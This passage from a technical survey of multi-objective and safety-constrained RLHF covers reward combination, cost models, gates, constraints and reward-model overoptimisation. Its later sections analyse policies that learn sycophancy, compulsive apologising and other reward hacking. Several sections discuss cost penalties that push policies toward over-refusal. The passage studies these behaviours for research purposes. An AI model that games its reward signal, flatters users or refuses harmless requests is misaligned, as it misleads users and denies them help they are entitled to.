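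Adding correlated rewards causes a further distortion, because the variation they share counts once for each reward. Reward vectors are prone to this because their entries overlap. Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the correlation before adding the rewards. On tool-calling tasks with three or four rewards, their method achieved a training reward almost 4 per cent higher than GDPO's, but its accuracy on held-out problems was no better.

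Their correction can reverse a reward. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the lower-weighted reward gets a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a maths experiment where the correctness and format rewards were almost identical, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Merging or dropping near-duplicate entries before training is safer.

### A separate gradient for each reward

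All these methods combine the rewards before calculating the update. ORPG, from September 2026, first calculates a separate gradient for each reward, meaning the direction of parameter change that would raise that reward fastest. It then combines the two gradients according to the angle between them:

1. If the gradients broadly agree, ORPG reduces the dominance of the larger one. Suppose one is nine times as long as the other and their cosine similarity is 0.6. A plain sum would combine them at 9 to 1, and ORPG combines them at about 7 to 1.
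2. If they conflict and the rewards are equally important, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other.
3. If they conflict and one reward has priority, it leaves that reward's gradient alone and removes the opposing part from the other.

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it for 100 steps on about 51,000 general instructions, with four responses per prompt. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored the responses, one for helpfulness and the other for harm. The researchers used separate prompts to set the scale of each score, which avoids exaggerating small differences between responses to a single prompt. The table gives averages over three test sets and three training runs. GD²PO is a variant of GDPO that filters out conflicting advantages.

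| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| GD²PO | 5.17 | 6.46 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| ORPG without the rules for conflicts | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Most of the improvement came from balancing gradients that already agreed. Direct conflict was rare. The researchers recorded none with simple addition, and the full method had to resolve conflicts in only 6.5 per cent of updates. Helpfulness and safety may therefore interfere with each other less through opposing gradients than through one gradient dominating the other. However, the final scores came from the same two models that supplied the training rewards, so higher scores could reflect overoptimisation rather than better answers.

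The researchers also trained the model on maths, with correctness taking priority over length. With ORPG, average accuracy rose from 65.5 to 66.7 per cent and responses became 19 per cent shorter, while GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO ended at 59 to 61 per cent. Little of that lead came from the gradient rules, since simply adding the separate gradients gave 66.0 per cent. All the ORPG versions compared lengths only among correct responses, while the other methods could reward a short wrong answer. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that making the length reward depend on correctness protects accuracy.

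ORPG requires a full gradient calculation for every reward, and Fang and colleagues have built and tested rules for only two rewards. A developer with a 19-entry vector would have to group the entries before using ORPG.

### Putting a target vector in the prompt

The methods above each produce one fixed balance between objectives. Multi-Objective Control (MOC), like MO-ODPO, trains a single policy to follow a vector of weights in the prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. But MOC also treats these numbers as targets for the rewards. It uses PPO to raise the weighted rewards and adds a penalty when the average reward vector is too far from the requested one. At each step, it recalculates how much each of these two goals counts.

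The penalty can push a reward down when it exceeds its target. If the request is 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the policy's average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty favours more helpfulness and less harmlessness. This makes MOC, like MO-ODPO, a poor choice for safety. The targets also mean little unless the rewards are on a comparable scale.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained Llama models on 11 vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match, to check whether the order of the results matched the order of the requests. MOC scored 1.00 on both the humour–helpfulness and harmlessness–helpfulness pairs. Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91 respectively, and Rewarded Soups scored 1.00 and 0.96. Training a separate policy for each vector also gave 1.00, but they did this for only five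 vectors.

MOC's results also covered more of the reward space, as measured by hypervolume, the area that a set of results dominates when plotted by its two rewards. For humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was 14.2, compared with 6.8 for the best alternative, but for harmlessness and helpfulness it was only 10.2, compared with 9.3. MOC also responded sensibly to vectors between those used in training. Reward models supplied all the scores, so the experiments show that the policy follows the numbers, but not whether users would notice the intended difference.

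### When one objective falls as others rise

Training on several rewards can raise some and lower others even when the combined score keeps rising. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference. They count a run as interfering if one objective falls from its peak by more than the noise level and by more than 15 per cent of its range, while another improves.

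Their main experiment used maths problems and rewarded accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They trained three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters with ten methods of combining the rewards or their gradients, including equal weights and a method of their own. The objectives interfered in 19 of the 30 runs with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and accuracy was always the one that fell. With GRPO, they interfered in 21 of 30 runs.

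The results depended more on the model than on the method. In both sets of runs, all but one of the interfering cases came from the two Qwen2.5 models. The third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, usually improved on all three objectives. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 67 to 51 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 31 to 80 per cent on Qwen3-8B-Base.

To check that reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with accuracy as the only reward. It reached 53.5 per cent accuracy, against 35.9 per cent with all three rewards. Part of this gap may come from how they defined conciseness. A response earned that reward if it was shorter than the average of all earlier training responses, so the limit fell as responses got shorter. Average length fell from 989 tokens to 113. A fixed limit might have reduced accuracy less, although Liu and colleagues also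 saw accuracy fall with one.

Lu and Jiang explain interference through covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. For a small update:

change in a reward's average ≈ step size × covariance of that reward with the combined score

In the running example, if the four responses are equally likely, the covariance between quality and the raw sum is −0.14, because the safest response has low quality. A step of size 0.1 would lower average quality from 0.663 to 0.649 while making the average response safer. With separately normalised rewards, the covariance of each reward with the total is +0.39, so a step would improve both quality and safety.

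The formula describes only the next step and doesn't predict where training ends. It fitted the results of an instruction-following test, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42 per cent of prompts and declined slightly. But in the maths runs, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts and still fell well below its peak.

Their fix, called COVER, tracks each objective's covariance during training and raises its weight whenever the covariance is below a target, but never lowers a weight. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with REINFORCE, the highest target raised final accuracy from 35.8 to 43.5 per cent but made responses somewhat less concise. By the end of training, accuracy's share of the total weight had risen from a third to 74 per cent.

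COVER didn't prevent a sudden collapse in summarisation, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. In the maths runs with GRPO, it did no better than equal weights. It is therefore more useful for detecting problems than for reliably fixing them, since a falling covariance shows which objective has stopped benefiting from the updates.

The safety experiment failed for a simpler reason. The policy's harmlessness score already averaged 0.999 out of 1 before training. The score came from a classifier that detects toxic language, so a polite answer with dangerous instructions could still score well. COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25, and the score stayed at 0.999. The policy can't learn much from a nearly constant score at any weight, and normalising it separately would mostly magnify its noise. A developer can check for this before training by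 scoring a sample of the policy's own responses to harmful requests. If almost all of them get the same safety score even though people can tell safe responses from unsafe ones, the developer needs a different safety model.

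## Producing a safety score and deciding what it may override

Response B has the highest quality score in the running example, so only its cost score can keep it out of training. The developer needs a cost score with a reliable sign and a rule for how far that score can override quality.

### Training a cost model

Helpfulness and harm need separate labels because they often pull in opposite directions. Complete instructions for making methamphetamine help the person who asked for them but are extremely harmful. In *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues asked about 70 crowdworkers to label answers that Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, gave to provocative questions. The workers checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and called it safe only if it posed no risk of any kind. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for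 helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, found that workers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69 per cent) and safety (67 per cent) separately than when they gave one overall preference (62 per cent). A separate cost model also avoids using one number for both aims, which matters if helpfulness and harmlessness use the same neurons in incompatible ways, as an earlier section described.

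The cost model learns from the rankings and the safety labels together. For a pair in which people judged response w more harmful than response l, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(c_w − c_l) − ln σ(s_w × c_w) − ln σ(s_l × c_l)

Here c is the cost, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The ranking term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. The two label terms compare each response with an imaginary response of zero cost, on the border between safe and unsafe. Unsafe responses should therefore have positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

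For B (unsafe, cost +1) and A (safe, cost −2), the three terms are 0.05, 0.31 and 0.13, so the loss is 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs would leave the ranking term unchanged, but it would give A a cost of +1 despite its safe label and raise the loss to 1.38. The labels therefore fix where zero lies. They also let a developer read a cost as a rough probability. B's cost of +1 means about a 73 per cent chance that it is unsafe, and D's cost of −1 means the same chance that it is safe. The chance of being safe is 88 per cent for A and 98 per cent for C.

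### How far to trust the sign and the size

In 2023, Ji and colleagues reported that their cost model gave the correct sign for 95.62 per cent of held-out responses, but correctly identified the more harmful of two responses only 74.37 per cent of the time. People also found severity harder to judge. In a larger version of the dataset, workers agreed on whether a response was safe 81.68 per cent of the time, but on which of two responses was less harmful only 60.91 per cent of the time.

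The ranking figure probably overstates how well the model judges severity. The annotation rules placed every safe response above every unsafe one, so a model that gets the signs right also correctly ranks mixed pairs, which contain one safe and one unsafe response. If a third of the test pairs were mixed and the model ranked 95 per cent of them correctly, its accuracy on the remaining pairs would be about 64 per cent.

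A developer should therefore be wary of using the size of a cost as a label. The costs of A and C, −2 and −4, are good evidence that both are safe but only weak evidence that C is safer. If the developer built preference pairs from costs alone, about a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

The size of the cost score still carries some information. Ji and colleagues also trained policies with 14 harm classifiers in place of the cost model. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the cost model to Alpaca-7B in 82.6 per cent of comparisons, against 64.5 per cent for the better classifier version. A graded score seems to help a policy improve step by step even when many individual rankings are wrong, though the two versions also differed in ways other than the use of rankings.

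The safety score's sign became less reliable after the first round of training. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds, adding new attack prompts and answers from the latest policy. Sign accuracy was 95.62 per cent in the first round, 84.54 in the second and 85.88 in the third, while ranking accuracy stayed between 74 and 76 per cent. Later responses were probably harder to classify because obvious failures had become rarer. A developer who relies on the sign needs to measure its accuracy again on the current policy's responses.

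*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the rankings themselves can give a response's cost the wrong sign. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so if all five are safe, the comparisons could push the worst one's cost above zero, marking it as unsafe. This depends on how the loss counts labels. In the version that Dai and colleagues print, every comparison includes both responses' safety labels. Once the highest-cost safe response reaches zero, the labels pull its cost down at least as strongly as the comparisons push it up, so comparisons among safe responses cannot by themselves push it above zero. The examples of misread wording in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* are more convincing. In one, the older cost model marked a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

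### Scoring against a written guideline

An ordinary cost model learns one definition of harm in training, so a new policy on, say, violence in fiction would require new labels and retraining. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a model that takes the safety guideline as input along with the conversation. It returns a score from 0 to 1, where higher means safer, the reverse of a cost.

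The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score safety, using real conversations from existing safety datasets and changing only the guidelines. In some examples, they added a rule that made a previously acceptable response unsafe. In others, they used stricter and more lenient versions of one rule, and trained the model to score the same response as safer under the lenient version. An AI model wrote these versions, but the one meant to be stricter was not always stricter. The researchers therefore kept a pair only when a statistical test indicated that the strict version also forbade at least 95 per cent of the responses forbidden by the lenient one.

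On CoSApien, a benchmark with unusual guidelines, the model reached an F1 score of 94.6 per cent, compared with 86.9 for the best alternative. F1 combines how many unsafe responses a model catches with how many of the responses it flags are actually unsafe. On DynaBench, another test of custom rules, it scored 75.8 per cent, slightly above the 73.4 of the Llama model it was built from. Its calibration error on BeaverTails was 0.017, compared with 0.092 for the best existing model. Judging severity remained difficult. On comparisons from the Safe RLHF data, it chose the safer response 76.3 per cent of the time, far above the best alternative's 64.2 per cent but close to the 2023 cost model's figure.

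Deleting a rule from the guideline did not reliably stop the model from applying it. The model flagged 84 per cent of responses that broke a given rule. Removing the rule lowered that rate by only 13 percentage points, while replacing the rule with explicit permission lowered it by 71. Developers who want to allow something should therefore say so in the guideline.

Jiang and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B with the product of the safety score and a helpfulness score as its reward. Under online reinforcement learning, their scoring model gave the best combined result for all five guidelines reported, mostly because its policies were more helpful. With a guideline for an Arab publisher, for example, helpfulness was 4.75 and safety 0.77, compared with 3.80 and 0.92 when plain Llama was the scorer. Under every guideline, policies trained with their scorer were less safe than those trained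 with plain Llama. The researchers consider the policies trained with plain Llama overly cautious, but a developer who can't accept the lower safety should not use the product of the two scores as the only reward. The researchers also did not test whether a policy would learn to satisfy the wording of a guideline while defeating its purpose.

Where a separate scorer would take too much computation, the policy's internal activations can supply a score. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, trained a small classifier on each layer's activations at the end of a response and combined their outputs. They used the combined score to set the confidence assigned to each stored label in DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of unsafe answers was 5.9 per cent, against 10.8 with ordinary DPO and 4.8 with online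 training, which took about 300 times as much computation. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the method barely improved on DPO (24.6 against 25.7 per cent).

### The score as a weighted term

The simplest way to use a cost is to subtract a multiple of it from the quality score:

reward = quality − λ × cost

Which response wins depends on λ:

| λ | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
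| 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | B |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 0.65 | C |

B scores highest when λ is below 0.033, and A scores highest when λ is between 0.033 and 0.1. Above 0.1, C, the short and cautious response, scores highest even though A is already safe. The score rises with every further drop in cost, so with a large λ the policy can gain more by becoming still safer than by becoming more useful.

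Even if A is selected, GRPO would make the unsafe response B more probable at λ = 0.05, because B's reward of 0.80 is above the group's average of 0.74. D, which is safe, has the lowest reward. B has the lowest reward only when λ exceeds 0.175, and by then C has the highest.

A cap that subtracts λ × cost only when the cost is positive solves the problem in this example, because safe responses are then ranked on quality alone. Any λ above 0.35 gives the order A, C, D, B. Multiplying quality by the probability that a response is safe, as Jiang and colleagues do with their scores, gives the same order (0.66, 0.54, 0.37 and 0.23), because that probability can't rise above 1. But a response with a 50 per cent chance of being safe still scores higher than a certainly safe one if it is more than twice as helpful.

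### The score as a gate or a priority

A gate discards every response with a positive cost before the rest are compared on quality. This removes B, and pairing the highest-quality remaining response with the lowest gives A over D. The size of a cost no longer matters, so C's cost of −4 gives it no advantage.

But B also disappears from the training data, so the policy isn't directly trained to avoid writing it. If every response to a prompt is unsafe, no responses are left to train on, even though the policy most needs correcting on such prompts.

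Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, keep the unsafe responses and give each pair a label that depends on both responses' safety. They first identify the more helpful response in the pair, then assign these values:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Label | Training favours |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1.0 | The more helpful one, strongly |
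| Safe | Safe | +0.5 | The more helpful one |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | The less helpful one |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 | The less helpful one, strongly |

When both responses are unsafe, the less helpful one wins because vague instructions for causing harm are less dangerous than good ones. If the quality scores stand in for helpfulness, B loses to each of the other three with a label of −1.0, and A beats D with +0.5. The values come from one formula:

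label = 1.5 × (more helpful response is safe) − 0.5 × (less helpful response is safe) − 0.5

Each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The loss is the squared distance between the label, divided by a constant τ, and the change in the two responses' relative log-probability since the reference policy:

loss = (ln[π(more)/π_ref(more)] − ln[π(less)/π_ref(less)] − label/τ)²

With τ = 1, a label of −1.0 trains the policy to cut the more helpful response's probability, relative to the other's, to 37 per cent of its starting value. A smaller τ makes the target change larger. The method uses only the sign of the cost and which response is more helpful.

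Trained on a mixture of helpfulness and safety data, versions of Mistral-7B gave these results, where the last column is the share of harmless answers to prompts designed to draw out harmful ones:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Harmless answers (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91 |
| DPO, mixed data | 14.71 | 39.71 |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.15 | 89.76 |
| Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization | 13.33 | 95.24 |

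IPO is related to DPO and also uses a squared loss, but with the same target for every pair. IPO alone achieves most of the improvement over DPO here, so the four labels may have contributed only the last few points. They mattered more in a second experiment, which started from Zephyr, an already trained chat model. Zephyr wrote two answers to each of 9,000 harmful prompts, and other models judged their safety and helpfulness. The researchers then trained it on the 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers. Training with the four labels raised the share of harmless answers from 62.9 to 88.8 per cent, compared with 72.8 for IPO and 74.4 for DPO.

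In reinforcement learning, a priority rule can work on advantages instead of pairs. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call one reward primary and the other auxiliary. If a response's two advantages have the same sign, their method adds them. If the signs differ, it shrinks the primary advantage without ever reversing it:

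combined advantage = primary × (1 − tanh(α × |auxiliary| / |primary|))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the bracket stays positive. The developer sets α, the weight on the auxiliary reward. The table makes safety primary and quality auxiliary, with α = 1:

| Response | Plain sum of advantages | Priority rule, using the cost | Priority rule, using a safe-or-unsafe label |
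|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| B | −0.08 | −0.36 | −0.63 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| D | −1.41 | −1.41 | 0.02 |

Applying the rule to the cost still ranks unsafe B above safe D. The rule's guarantee depends on whether a response is above or below the group's average, and D is less safe than average even though its cost is negative. Using only the sign of the cost as the primary reward restores the right order. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean again, which would make the values for C and D slightly negative but keep them above B.

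Most of the evidence for this method comes from maths and tool use. With correctness as the primary reward and length as the auxiliary one, average maths accuracy rose from 53.4 to 59.9 per cent, while adding the two rewards together lowered it to 51.0. Safety was the primary reward in only one set of experiments, on models that read images as well as text. Yuan and colleagues report that safety improved in those experiments and helpfulness was maintained.

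### The score as a constraint

Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful policy whose responses all have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't readily guarantee that for every possible response, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d. With d = 3, for example, the average cost must be −3 or lower. Writing J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus d, the method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into a single problem:

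min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ × J_C

If a policy breaks the limit, J_C is positive, and raising λ can make the penalty as large as necessary. If the policy stays within the limit, the worst λ for it is zero, so only helpfulness counts. The policy that does best against its worst λ is therefore the most helpful one within the limit.

Training alternates between the two parts. The policy takes a PPO step on the advantage (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ), where the division stops the step from growing with λ. The multiplier then moves in the direction that increases λ × J_C. Taking the derivative with respect to ln λ, which keeps λ positive, gives

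ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × J_C

where α is now the multiplier's learning rate. The training program estimates J_C from a moving average of recent costs.

The four example responses have an average cost of −1.5. With d = 0, this average satisfies the limit even though B is unsafe. If α = 0.04, the multiplier λ falls from 1 to 0.94 and training shifts towards helpfulness. With d = 3, J_C is +1.5 and the multiplier rises from 1 to 1.06. Dai and colleagues used d = 0 in their first round and d = 3 in the other two.

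Over three rounds, the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. Each round also added human labels and new attack prompts, so the multiplier alone did not produce the gain. To test the multiplier more directly, the researchers trained policies with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the moving multiplier, according to GPT-4.

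*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that read images. Other work addresses a weakness of limiting only the average cost, which is that very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two such methods. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* still limits the average but replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the limit is exceeded. For rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty weight of 10 keeps the best policy's average cost within 0.1 of the limit.

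### Computing the multiplier beforehand

Moving the multiplier and the policy together can make training unstable, and the right λ changes whenever the policy does. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid this by finding λ before training starts. For any fixed λ, the ideal policy under a KL penalty has a known formula, the one behind DPO, with r + λh in place of the score. Here h is how far a response's negative cost exceeds the required average. Substituting that policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone:

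D(λ) = β × average over prompts of ln(average over responses of e^((r + λh)/β))

The responses come from the reference policy, so a developer can sample and score them once. The slope of D at any λ equals the average of h under the ideal policy for that λ. At D's lowest point the slope is zero, so the policy exactly meets the limit. D has no local minima other than the global one, and with one constraint the developer searches over a single number.

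Suppose the reference policy writes the four responses equally often, β is 0.1 and the average cost must be −2 or lower. With λ = 0, the ideal policy writes response B 69 per cent of the time. D(λ) is lowest at λ = 0.069, where the ideal policy writes response A 52 per cent of the time, response C 28 per cent, response B 18 per cent and response D 2 per cent. The average cost is then exactly −2, but nearly one response in five is still unsafe, because C's cost of −4 offsets B's cost of +1.

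Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, computed multipliers for eight safety targets and trained policies with a form of DPO. The trained policies' safety scores came close to the predicted scores, but the same cost model produced both, so the comparison tests the optimisation, not the cost model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method offered a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the alternatives tested, including the policy from the first round of Safe RLHF.

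The method requires the trained policy to be safer than the reference policy by a set margin. Because this limit is relative, adding a constant to all the costs for a prompt has no effect, so the method works even if the cost model puts zero in the wrong place. But it can't establish that a response is safe in absolute terms. In online training, the developer would need to recompute λ after changing the cost model, the prompts or the reference policy.

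### Over-refusal, tuning and wrong signs

None of these experiments compares all three uses on the same policy and data, but the running example shows how errors in the cost model affect each use. In the middle column below, the cost model wrongly rates B safe, with a cost of −1. In the last column, it wrongly rates A unsafe, with a cost of +1. The constraint again requires an average cost of −2, and the multiplier is recomputed for each case.

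| Use of the score | Correct costs | B wrongly safe | A wrongly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted term, λ = 0.05 | A wins | B wins | B wins |
| Gate | A wins | B wins | C wins |
| Constraint | A 52%, B 18%, C 28% | A 34%, B 43%, C 22% | A 10%, B 28%, C 58% |

Mistaking a harmful response for a safe one is most dangerous with a gate, because nothing else prevents the response from being chosen. Picking the highest-quality response that passes the gate also tends to select these errors, since on a harmful prompt that response may well be the one that complied and escaped detection. With sign accuracy of about 86 per cent, as in the later rounds, a group of eight responses would contain at least one wrong sign about 70 per cent of the time if the errors were independent.

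A false unsafe label can also do harm beyond losing a good answer. With the weighted term, wrongly labeling A unsafe ranks B first, even though B is actually unsafe. With the gate, C wins, and if the cost model often labels useful answers on sensitive subjects unsafe, mainly refusals will pass. Under a constraint, the error can affect other prompts because they all share one multiplier. False alarms on medical questions raise the average cost, which increases the multiplier and makes the policy more cautious about everything else. Tracking the average cost separately for each type of prompt would reveal this.

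Even with correct costs, an uncapped weighted term encourages over-refusal, since a refusal often has the lowest cost. A gate gives no credit for safety beyond its threshold. A constraint stops pushing the policy towards lower costs once it meets the limit, but a strict limit such as −3 can still favour refusals over safe, useful answers. The developer should test the trained policy on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Jiang and colleagues' model had F1 scores of 0.94 on XSTest and 0.83 on OR-Bench, two benchmarks of such requests, but those results measure the scorer, not the policies trained with it.

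A gate needs only a threshold. A weighted term takes the most trial and error, because the useful range of λ depends on the scales of both the reward and the safety score, and each value of λ needs its own training run. A constraint replaces λ with a limit that is easier to interpret. However, the version that adjusts during training also needs a starting value and a learning rate, and the version that is computed once needs a large scored sample.

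For preference pairs, the best starting point is a gate with a margin around zero, plus pairs that compare a safe response with a clearly unsafe one. If the developer sends every response with a cost between −1 and +1 to human reviewers, B and D are no longer labeled automatically, and the only remaining automatic pair is A over C. For reinforcement learning, a capped penalty keeps the same priority and still discourages the policy from producing B.

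## How errors in the reward model carry over into the policy

Training raises the probability of responses that score highly, whether or not the scores are correct. A small, rare error in the reward model can therefore become one of the policy's most common faults, while other errors of the same size have almost no effect. The difference depends mainly on how often the policy already writes the wrongly scored responses and how strongly training optimizes for higher scores.

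### Exponential tilting

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, from which DPO follows, also shows how errors grow:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The name for multiplying the original probabilities by e^(r(y)/β) in this way is exponential tilting. Z again makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the reward model overscores a habit, such as praising the user's question, by 1.0, and that responses with and without the habit would otherwise score the same. The odds of the habit (its probability divided by the probability of its absence) grow by a factor of e^(1.0/β). A habit found in 1 per cent of responses starts with odds of 0.0101. At β = 0.2 the factor is e^5, or 148, so the odds rise to 1.5 and the habit appears in 60 per cent of responses. At β = 1 the factor is only 2.7, and the share rises to 2.7 per cent. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

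| Share before training (%) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 69 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 60 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 23 | 45 | 94 | over 99.9 |
| 50 | 73 | 88 | 99.3 | over 99.9 |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, an error of 1.0 means that the reward model predicts 73 per cent of labellers will prefer the response with the habit when they are evenly split. This is not an extreme error, and a test of ranking accuracy would hardly detect it. If 1 per cent of responses have the habit, fewer than 2 per cent of random pairs contain one response with it and one without, so the error can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points.

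The formula describes an ideal end point, which a real run approaches only if it trains for long enough. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the formula to trace a bias from the raters' choices, through the learned scores, to the odds of one response over another, and notes that the size of the effect in real systems has not been measured. Runs without a KL penalty, like *Nemotron-Cascade*, have no β to keep the policy close to the reference model, so only the length of training and the size of its steps limit how far an error can grow.

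### Common habits and very high scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact change in how often a habit appears:

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

p is the share of the reference policy's responses that have the habit, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over responses with the habit, and m₀ is the average over responses without it. In the example with p = 0.01 and β = 0.2, m₁ is 148, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.47, which gives the rise of 59 percentage points.

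One example of such a habit is agreeing with a user's false belief. When a policy is so confident in the facts that it almost never agrees, p(1 − p) is close to zero, which nearly eliminates the amplification. How much protection this offers depends on β. In the table above, a habit found in one response in 10,000 stays rare at β = 0.2 but spreads to most responses at β = 0.1.

The formula also shows that whether a habit becomes more or less common can depend on β. When the penalty is strong, a habit becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average, which is the covariance rule that Lu and Jiang used for small updates. When the penalty is weak, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few extremely high scores can make a habit more common even if its average score is low.

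Suppose 10 per cent of responses agree with a false belief. Nine in ten of these score 0 and one in ten scores 2.0, for an average of 0.2. Every response that corrects the user scores 0.6. At β = 1, training lowers agreement from 10 to 9.1 per cent. At β = 0.5, it raises agreement to 17.5 per cent, and at β = 0.2, to 92 per cent. A developer who compared only the two groups' average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy in all three cases.

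In experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found that reward scores favoured agreement, and this bias predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more drastic case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. As a result, the policy kept apologising, and the training run collapsed.

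### A predictive reward that makes responses worse

A reward can predict quality well on the reference policy's responses and still lower quality when training pushes hard enough. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. The reward is 60 per cent true acceptability (the chance that the response is acceptable) and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour:

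| Response | Original probability | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Under the original probabilities, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, and the reward correctly ranks 92 per cent of randomly drawn pairs of different responses. The misranked pairs all include the third response, which is rare and has the highest reward by a small margin.

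Applying the tilting formula at different values of β gives these averages:

| β | Share of third response (%) | Average reward | True acceptance rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 2 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, both averages rise because probability moves from the second response to the first. Once the second response has almost disappeared, the reward can rise further only if probability moves from the first response to the third. The reward then keeps rising while the acceptance rate falls, and below a β of about 0.008 the policy is worse than it was before training. These values of β look small only because the rewards differ by at most 0.16. The formula depends on the ratio of score to β, so multiplying all the rewards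 and β by 100 would leave the policy unchanged.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

To observe this pattern in real models, researchers need a gold reward they can measure throughout training. Human judgements cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of those labels.

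They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score along the way. In both cases it rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

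The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward first rises, and b describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

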